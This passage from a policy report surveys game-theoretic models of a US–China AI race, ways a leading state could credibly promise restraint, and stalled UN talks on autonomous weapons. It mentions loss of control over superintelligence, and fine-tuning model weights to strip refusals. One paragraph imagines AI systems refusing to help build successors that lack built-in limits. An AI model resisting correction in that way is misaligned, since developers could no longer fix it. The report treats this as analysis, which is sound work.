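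The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has published two newer models that include shared danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. In the model, one of them is certain to develop AGI, and the first to do so receives A while the other receives B. A country at the baseline pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of AGI or a war between great powers.

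Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, they are in a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 2, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if c is more than 2.

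In this model, racing is always the best reply to racing, because c is the same whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. A country that was frightened enough might then hold back even if its rival did not.

Abraham and colleagues also examine a repeated version of the game in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and both countries meanwhile earn returns from ordinary AI. Restraint is easier to sustain if these returns are good and AGI seems distant. With the same numbers, c set at 1 and interim returns that match the payoffs in the first table, a threat to accelerate forever after any cheating preserves restraint only if p is above one half. As p approaches zero, the condition becomes the same as in the one-shot game. They keep p constant, but if AGI became more likely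 with each round, restraint might fail just before AGI arrived. A state that foresaw this would have a reason to cheat earlier.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play helps in the textbook game because a cheated state can still retaliate, but here a pre-emptive strike might leave it unable to. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse and loss of control.

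Holding back alone requires much more fear than holding back together. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how costly a loss of control over superintelligence must be before a state prefers to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

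- A mutual pause is stable if losing control would cost at least about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth.
- A state would pause while its rival raced only if losing control would cost at least about 8.9 times as much as a safe win is worth.

A clear lead changes this. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. It would pause alone once the harm from losing control reached about 1.4 times the value of winning. The laggard would keep racing until the harm reached about 3.6 times that value. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6, the laggard's best reply to the leader's pause would be to pause too.

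These thresholds probably understate what a state would lose by stopping completely. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and the leader in this example would win about 62% of the time even if the laggard raced. So "pausing" here is closer to developing slowly and safely than to a moratorium. The states also choose only once, so neither can resume if the other cheats.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop AI and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, racing and a slower approach called pacing are both equilibria, and if it is high, only pacing is. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up,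 while the leader advances to a certain distance beyond safety research and then waits. The leader holds back even though its rival does not, because it would suffer from a disaster too. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though governments do not maximise profits.

Information has opposite effects in the older and newer models. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took greater risks when they knew more about each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder if firms can hide their progress for a time. The likely reason is that teams in the older model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to their rivals, so knowing a rival's position only helps them judge whether a gamble is worthwhile. When players can respond, seeing a rival's progress lets them react before the rival builds a large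 lead. States that want conditional restraint to last therefore need early evidence of cheating.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that is six months ahead of a follower. If the leader halts alone, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause alone for longer than six months without losing its lead, but not indefinitely.

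If both sides pause, each needs time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a cheater could advance. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. Deterring cheating therefore requires more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents voluntary cooperation from starting. Gan's inputs are assumptions, many of them from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the exact dates mean little. But the underlying problem applies to any pause that limits AI development while letting computing power grow.

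### Forgiveness and small concessions

Racing forever after one offence is a dangerous policy for states that may misread each other. Under tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, a state holds back in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat to the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. Tit-for-tat requires somewhat more patience than permanent retaliation. With the payoffs in the first table, δ must be at least 2/3, because otherwise a state could profit by alternating between racing and holding back.

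Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one player wrongly believes that the other has cheated, the two take turns retaliating, and each averages a payoff of about 2.5 per round instead of the 3 from mutual restraint. Another mistake can turn this into a mutual race. A more forgiving player sometimes ignores an apparent offence, which ends the cycle. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund calculated how often a player can do this before rivals exploit it. For very patient players with these payoffs, the limit is one offence in three.

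Forgiving tit-for-tat, which leaves some offences unpunished, would be useful for AI because a government may not know whether an incident was ordered, accidental or caused by an agent acting on its own. But a state can safely overlook an offence only if the offence could not let its rival win the arms race. The strategy therefore suits minor cyber incidents better than a secret attempt to build superintelligence.

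In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT), a way for hostile states to begin cooperating. Under GRIT, restraint starts out unilateral and becomes conditional on the rival's response. One state announces a small concession in advance and carries it out on schedule, in a way its rival can check, whether or not the rival has agreed to respond. It invites a concession in return and makes several more even if none comes at once. If the rival reciprocates, the concessions grow. If the rival exploits them, the first state retaliates in proportion, and it keeps its ability to do so throughout.

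In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw these events as a trial of the kind of approach Osgood had proposed. They are weak evidence that it works, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the previous year and they had been discussing a test ban for years. The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 also began with an announced unilateral step, but were too large to fit Osgood's advice to start small.

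*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified AI race took their opponent's previous choice into account when deciding whether to develop AI safely. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants in an experiment do not face the pressures of a government, but the result suggests that when a leading state offers concessions, the rival it wants to persuade may be the one most tempted to take risks.

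### Which game does AI resemble?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reason that a state would race because it believed superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful could also provoke a war before anyone completed it, or escape its makers' control. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

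Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for cheating on a restrained rival, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being cheated. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation. That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs, and 0 seems too mild for a state at the mercy of a rival with superintelligence, because it is only one point worse than a mutual race.

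An undated forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows more clearly when the race becomes a stag hunt. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from losing control of AI, and r the probability that the winner loses control. If neither side builds superintelligence, both receive 0. Building it while the rival pauses is worth (1 − r)W − rD. The race is a stag hunt if this is negative, which happens when r is greater than W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, any r above 10% is enough.

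The post notes that how bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold. But it does affect how much a state must trust its rival before pausing. Suppose r is 20%, winning is worth 1 and losing control is worth −9. If losing the race is worth −1, a state should pause if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is worth −10, it needs to be at least 81% confident. Fear of domination can therefore keep a race going even when both sides would prefer to stop.

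Critics of an agreement stress this fear. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable because a state could too easily break out and race to superintelligence. It also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who points out that a state can build a nuclear weapon without using it, whereas building superintelligence may amount to using it. A state that waited for its rival to cheat would then have no time to respond. In a stag hunt, cheating endangers the cheater, so a state has a reason not to cheat even without retaliation. This partly answers Ash's objection, but it does not help a state whose rival thinks the danger is small.

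Shared danger does not always favour restraint either. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% risk that, if it does not, China will build it and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. A government that considered these outcomes equally bad would build it. Verification could change the decision by lowering the 20% risk. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warn that civilian and military AI are often so alike that inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish from ordinary AI work, partly because it would need the largest data centres. They acknowledge that this may change if developers learn to spread training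 across many sites or need less computing power.

The answer also depends on what each government believes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way, but real governments may not. In the forum post's model, where losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that puts the risk of losing control at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. A rival that puts the risk at 20% would prefer a mutual pause, but if it expects the first state to race, its best choice is to race too.

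## Can a leading state make its rivals believe that it will hold back?

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its rivals, by which they mean using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under such a promise, the United States could still use AI to outgrow its rivals.

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from such a promise, though it may look like a gift to an adversary, because a preventive war against a country nearly as strong would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, which made it less able to win a nuclear war.

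### Why a growing lead can provoke an attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why states may fail to reach one even when each knows the other's strength and aims. Suppose a state expects to become much stronger. It could promise its rival a generous future share of whatever they dispute, but once stronger, it could demand a better deal. The rival foresees this and attacks while its chances are still good.

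In Powell's model of preventive war, if both states care enough about the future, a declining state attacks a rising one when Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the disputed goods that a war would destroy and Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the goods, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of victory to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make it attack, because Δ cannot exceed 1.

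A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, so by this logic a preventive attack on a nuclear power makes no sense. But a government might hope that striking a few data centres would not lead to nuclear war. Powell also shows that leaders may choose a war that is bad for their country if winning would help them stay in power. Leaders who expected a rival's AI to end their rule might accept a great deal of destruction.

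Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to making others believe a promise not to trample. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI might make the United States so rich and strong that a penalty that looks severe today would seem trivial. Its present behaviour is also weak evidence of how it would act then, because other countries can still constrain it now.

The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. In game theory, a player's "type" is a set of characteristics that others cannot see, such as how much a state would want to dominate its rivals. Most models of signalling assume that a state's type is fixed, but an election can bring in a more aggressive president, and a cautious leader may become more ambitious as domination becomes possible.

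### Four kinds of costly signal

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make a statement costly. A leader can tie hands, by arranging to suffer later if the state breaks its word, or sink costs, by giving up something now that the state can't recover. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by considering when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does next. The examples below apply all four to a promise of restraint in AI.

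| | Same cost whatever the state does next | Cost depends on what the state does next |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: money already spent on making AI systems obey rules | Reducible cost: computer chips handed to another country, which the state loses if it breaks its promise |
| Paid later | Installment cost: a long-term budget for the same work | Tying hands: a public promise that would damage the state's reputation if it broke it |

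CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives national AI policy statements and votes in international bodies as examples of tying hands.

Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. All four kinds made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs also did so when it was low. Leaders may react similarly. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both of Fearon's signals affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve in an experiment.

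These experiments tested threats, and a promise of restraint may work differently. A state that is determined to fight for some territory will usually accept greater losses to show it than a state that is bluffing. But when a state promises restraint, it has more to gain from being believed if it plans to break the promise than if it plans to keep it.

### How large must the penalty be?

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's approach to show this. In their model, the leading state gains V from trampling its rival if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained, and only the leading state knows which it is. It first sends a signal of size m. The rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival attacks, each side loses c. If it waits, the leading state obtains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to trample the rival or hold back. The rival loses much more than c if it is trampled,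 and both sides get 0 if the leading state holds back. Suppose V is 50 and c is 10.

If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained state will accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid an attack. An aggressive state will accept up to 60, because avoiding the attack saves it 10 and lets it go on to gain 50. It can therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept, so the rival learns nothing from the signal. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

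Kydd (2000) is more hopeful about costly signals, finding in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that they can reassure a rival if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A sunk cost does not meet that condition in the AI model, but a concession that would hurt an aggressive state more than a restrained one might. For example, helping a rival protect its nuclear forces would do little harm to a restrained state but could ruin an aggressive state's plans.

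Tying hands works better because the state pays m only if it tramples its rival. We can solve the game by starting with the last decision:

1. If the rival has not attacked, an aggressive state gets 50 − m by trampling it and 0 by holding back. It holds back if m is at least 50. A restrained state has no reason to trample in any case.
2. If the leading state has accepted a penalty of at least 50, the rival expects it to hold back and does not attack. If the leading state has accepted no penalty, the rival expects the worst and attacks.
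3. Either type of state gets 0 by accepting the penalty and −10 by refusing, so both accept it.

In general, both types hold back only if m is at least V. The rival never learns which type it faces, but it does not need to.

The rival cannot tell the types apart in this version, because an aggressive state does better by copying the promise than by being attacked. Patell and Guest therefore add a penalty, r, which an aggressive state suffers if it leaves its lead unused, because it fears that its rival will catch up. The table shows what such a state would do if its rival believed the promise.

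| Penalty m | Fear r | No promise, and the rival attacks | Promise, then trample | Promise, then hold back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | −10 | 10 | −15 | Promise, then trample |
| 60 | 5 | −10 | −10 | −5 | Promise, then hold back |
| 70 | 15 | −10 | −20 | −15 | No promise |

The aggressive state reveals itself only in the last row. This requires that breaking the promise and keeping it both be at least as bad for that state as an attack, so V ≤ m − c and c ≤ r. With V at 50 and c at 10, the penalty must be at least 60 and r at least 10. Binding an aggressive state is more useful than exposing it, because this outcome leads to war whenever the leading state is aggressive, while a penalty that stops both types prevents war altogether.

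The required penalty, m, rises quickly as the state's chance of escaping it grows. If there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will impose the penalty, m must be 200 to deter a state that would gain 50. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would be unusually well placed to escape punishment.

Patell and Guest argue that a restrained state's promise can also fail, because the state might turn aggressive after its rival has decided to wait. But in their model, a penalty of at least V deters aggressive states too, so this change matters only if the perceived gain grows larger than the penalty. That could easily happen, for example if the penalty were 50 and a new president valued domination at 500.

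The model also lets a state choose a penalty of any size, but real penalties for breaking a promise may be small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that a country that breaks a treaty usually loses trade and military cooperation. A country that had outgrown the rest of the world might hardly notice the loss. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of leading by example, but probably not enough to make the promise believable.

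A state that uses reducible costs stakes property instead of its reputation. It hands over something valuable at the start and gets it back, or keeps the use of it, only if it holds back. The property must still be worth at least V, but rivals do not have to rely on voters or other governments to punish the state later.

### Limits built into AI systems and chips

The leading state could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Its AI systems might lack the necessary abilities, or refuse to use them even if their operators asked.

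One proposal is to add clauses on respecting other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they want their AI systems to behave. The United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 statement with China, already contain US promises to respect sovereignty. Private companies build the leading American systems, so the government would probably have to require the clauses by law or contract. It could also publish the rules for changing a specification, audit any removal of the clauses and limit access to models without them.

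Even an easily removed clause would give rivals some evidence of American intentions, but no guarantee. Developers cannot yet ensure that models always follow their specifications, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. A government that wanted to overpower a rival could do this to its own models.

Chips might enforce limits on AI systems more reliably than training does. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are proposed mechanisms that would restrict what AI systems can do on a chip. According to Patell and Guest, the technology might take several years to develop. It would fail if the United States had enough chips without the mechanism. An AI system that could not plan an attack might still do general scientific research that led to new weapons. A limit broad enough to prevent this could also block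 research in medicine and other fields.

AI systems also help build their successors, so a safe system might help create one without the same limits. In theory, each system could refuse to work on a successor that lacked those limits. But such refusals would make it harder for developers to correct a system that had gone wrong, and a malicious government could use the same method to make its own principles permanent.

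### Laws that bind the president

Congress could make it harder for a president to order a first strike. Under the Constitution, Congress decides whether to go to war, but presidents have often used force without asking it first. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days unless it approves. President Barack Obama's administration argued that the 2011 air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. President Donald Trump's administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025.

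A new law could require the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. A bill from 2014 applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour, so a law with the same wording might not cover it. Neither that bill nor similar ones introduced in 2021 and 2023 became law.

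Covert action would be another way around such a law. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress about a covert action before it begins. But in extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or tell Congress afterwards "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline for telling Congress afterwards and ending the president's power to keep renewing the secrecy after 180 days. They would also require the president to inform the armed services and foreign affairs committees if a covert action might amount to a use of force.

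The Defense Department protects its most sensitive weapons through Special Access Programs, some of which it discloses to only a few people in Congress. Patell and Guest propose ending this extra secrecy for weapons developed with AI. They also suggest that the department promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression. This promise is close to a no-first-use pledge, but it would let the United States use the weapons against an enemy that had attacked by other means. Either step might alarm rivals by suggesting that new weapons were on the way.

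Legal limits could fail if Congress supported an attack, or if the president ignored the law and faced no consequences. A president could also withdraw a policy that rested only on a presidential memorandum. Rivals would have trouble checking whether officials had followed secret procedures. Still, laws address the type shift problem better than a president's personal assurances do, because they remain in force when a new president takes office. Appointing officials with a record of restraint gives less lasting assurance, since the next president can replace them.

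### Hostages, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest discuss three more ambitious mechanisms, and acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. If the third party returned it on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then before attacking.

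Computing power avoids this difficulty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips permanently in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it trampled a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. But the chips might be worth much less than V, especially once AI had made the United States far richer, and it could build replacements at home. It might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack. Patell and Guest also consider using prized historical artefacts as hostages, since AI could not make more of them.

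Active shields, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individual officers, while an active shield's lock would have to restrain the whole government. Rivals would need proof that nobody could remove the lock and that the United States had few other weapons suitable for a first strike.

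A shield must also detect attacks correctly. The United States could feed it false evidence of an attack to unlock the weapons and strike first, and an enemy could hide a real attack so that the weapons stayed locked. A geographical limit, such as a missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace, would be harder to fool because the missile would only have to track its own location. But such a missile would be useless for retaliation against that rival's territory, so a state could not rely on it for nuclear deterrence.

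Even a purely defensive weapon can threaten a rival if it stops the rival from retaliating. A country that could block every missile could attack without fear of retaliation, whatever it had promised about its defences. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon notes that concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo.

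Automatic penalties would take effect without anyone deciding to impose them. For example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

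A false alarm could cripple American defences, and an enemy might forge evidence to cause one. Allowing officials to cancel the penalty would reduce that danger, but an aggressive government could then cancel it too. The United States could also build new data centres without the switch, though the time and money required might deter it a little.

### Why it is hard to prove that a dangerous system does not exist

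Most of these measures depend on verification. To be sure that American AI could not be used for trampling, a rival would have to verify that every powerful system it knows about either cannot help or would refuse to, and that the United States has no other powerful systems.

Tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that it is absent, because a different request or further training might bring it out. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use and that nobody had altered it since. With full access, they could learn how to build a similar system.

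The second claim is harder to verify because it covers every place where a system might be hidden. A rival might have to track large numbers of chips across the United States to rule out a secret data centre. Even if it succeeded, it would have to worry about weapons that AI had helped design but that no longer needed AI to work.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to important markets. The standards would make it easier to monitor systems that states are willing to declare, but a government planning to overpower a rival would have a strong reason to leave its most important system unmarked.

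Some promises are easier to verify than a foreclosure guarantee, though they offer less protection. A rival can read a published law and perhaps count the chips held in a third country. These measures can give a state more to lose by using a dangerous system, but they do not show that it has no such system.

### How much does a rival's uncertainty help?

The model assumes that the leading state is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Real rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will be the one to gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. Patell and Guest think restraint is much more practical when rivals have these doubts, because the United States only has to keep a rival's fear below the level at which the rival would attack.

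Their model gives a rule for that level. A rival attacks if the probability of being trampled is greater than c/V_B, where V_B is what it would lose. If c is 10 and V_B is 100, the limit is 10%. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to trample the rival. The overall risk is 15%, so the rival attacks. New laws and other measures would not have to be perfect to change that decision. If they reduced the 60% chance to 40%, the overall risk would fall to 10% and the rival would wait.

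By the same rule, restraint is better at preventing a major war than a minor attack. If attacking would lead to a nuclear war in which the rival lost 80, the rival would attack only if it was more than 80% sure that it would otherwise be trampled. If it would lose only 2 by sabotaging a data centre, a risk of just over 2% would be enough.

The rule assumes that an attack always works. If an attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the United States, each of these limits would double, and the rival would never choose the nuclear war. The United States could therefore reinforce its promises by protecting its AI industry from attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making that industry more resilient.

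Uncertainty can also make war more likely. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* presents Monteiro's research with Alexandre Debs on states that become stronger by investing in their military. If rivals could see the investment clearly, their threat of war would deter it, so preventive war requires some uncertainty about whether the state is investing. This applies only partly to AI, because companies also invest for commercial reasons, but it suggests that secrecy about American AI projects could be dangerous even if it made rivals less sure of an American lead.

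Accurate information about intentions is not always reassuring either. In the 1930s, British leaders made concessions to Adolf Hitler while they were unsure of his aims, but Powell points out that they became more willing to fight as they learned what he wanted. If the United States intended to trample its rivals, better evidence of that would make them more likely to attack it.

The speed of AI progress also affects how much reassurance rivals need. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that American supremacy would depend on the size of the US lead, not on crossing a fixed threshold first. Reaching superintelligence a week early would not guarantee it, so China would have less to fear if it stayed close behind. Patell and Guest add that a rival that expected to catch up would need American restraint to last only until it did.

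In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at RAND, expects AI progress to come in many small steps and to be faster in some fields than in others. He thinks that promises alone cannot overcome the distrust between the United States and China, but that the United States could also show restraint in how it used each new capability. If its power grew gradually, rivals could watch how it behaved at each stage, which would ease both the power shift and the type shift problems. After a sudden leap, rivals would have no such record to judge by, and fear of the consequences might be the main thing keeping them from a preventive attack.

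## Could a pledge hold for autonomous weapons?

A no-first-use pledge suits autonomous weapons better than it suits a decisive strategic advantage, because the victim of a first attack with autonomous weapons could usually respond with its own. But both sides would have to agree on what counts as first use, and the victim would have to notice it.

### American policy

The United States has not pledged to refrain from using autonomous weapons, or from using them first. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using them. The main policy document is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon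 selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human action once activated.

All of these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term. The phrase covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require anyone to control it by hand.

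Three senior officials must approve a weapon covered by the directive before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need", but must now notify Congress. Congress has also asked for a yearly report, through 2029, on the autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

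Many people have misread the directive. A former Pentagon official recalls in the online magazine War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to imagine a hidden stock of killer robots, while many people inside the department thought the directive prohibited such weapons. The policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision.

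American officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Like a no-first-use pledge, this makes American behaviour depend on what rivals do first, but it concerns developing the weapons rather than using them, and it does not commit the United States to anything. The United States could still develop autonomous weapons before anyone else and, once they had passed review, use them first. Because development is secret, even a suspicion that China was building them might be enough to justify an American programme.

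The policy is now under revision. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which requires obedience within American forces but gives rivals no assurance.

In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department wants it to begin operating by October 2027. Many of its drones may never choose their own targets, but the more the United States invests in uncrewed weapons, the more it would give up by promising to limit their autonomy.

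### What China and Russia have said

In April 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also proposed defining them very narrowly, as lethal weapons that operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the conditions or the target, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

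A weapon would need all five features to meet the definition, so a drone with a working off switch would fall outside it, as would one that attacked only tanks. Few commanders would want a weapon that had all five, so China would give up almost nothing by supporting the ban. In 2022 China suggested banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described in much the same terms, and regulating "acceptable" ones.

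The Chinese military has been trying to automate much of its work. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, cites CSET's analysis of thousands of its procurement requests since 2022. The military has sought prototypes of AI that can pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. These requests show what the military wants, which may be well beyond what it has. But they are consistent with a policy of opposing the use of autonomous weapons while continuing to develop them.

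Russia opposes new rules more openly. It argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In 2023 a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for binding rules by 2026.

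AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts agreed on a text in September 2026. That November, the parties held a review conference in Geneva to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

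Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the supporters of a treaty offered to negotiate an "instrument" whose legal force states would settle later. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, the proposal contained neither. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the other accounts agree on the outcome. States will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

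By contrast, resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed by large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

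These resolutions are not binding, and some of the strongest military powers have not supported them. In 2023 Russia and India voted against the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning that it could lead to global governance, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The moratorium on anti-satellite tests followed a similar pattern, attracting many states that had never carried out such a test.

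Two rivals could make a no-first-use pledge without the consent of all 128 governments in the Geneva talks, but they would still need a shared definition of autonomous weapons, which the talks have failed to produce.

### Why a breach would be hard to define and detect

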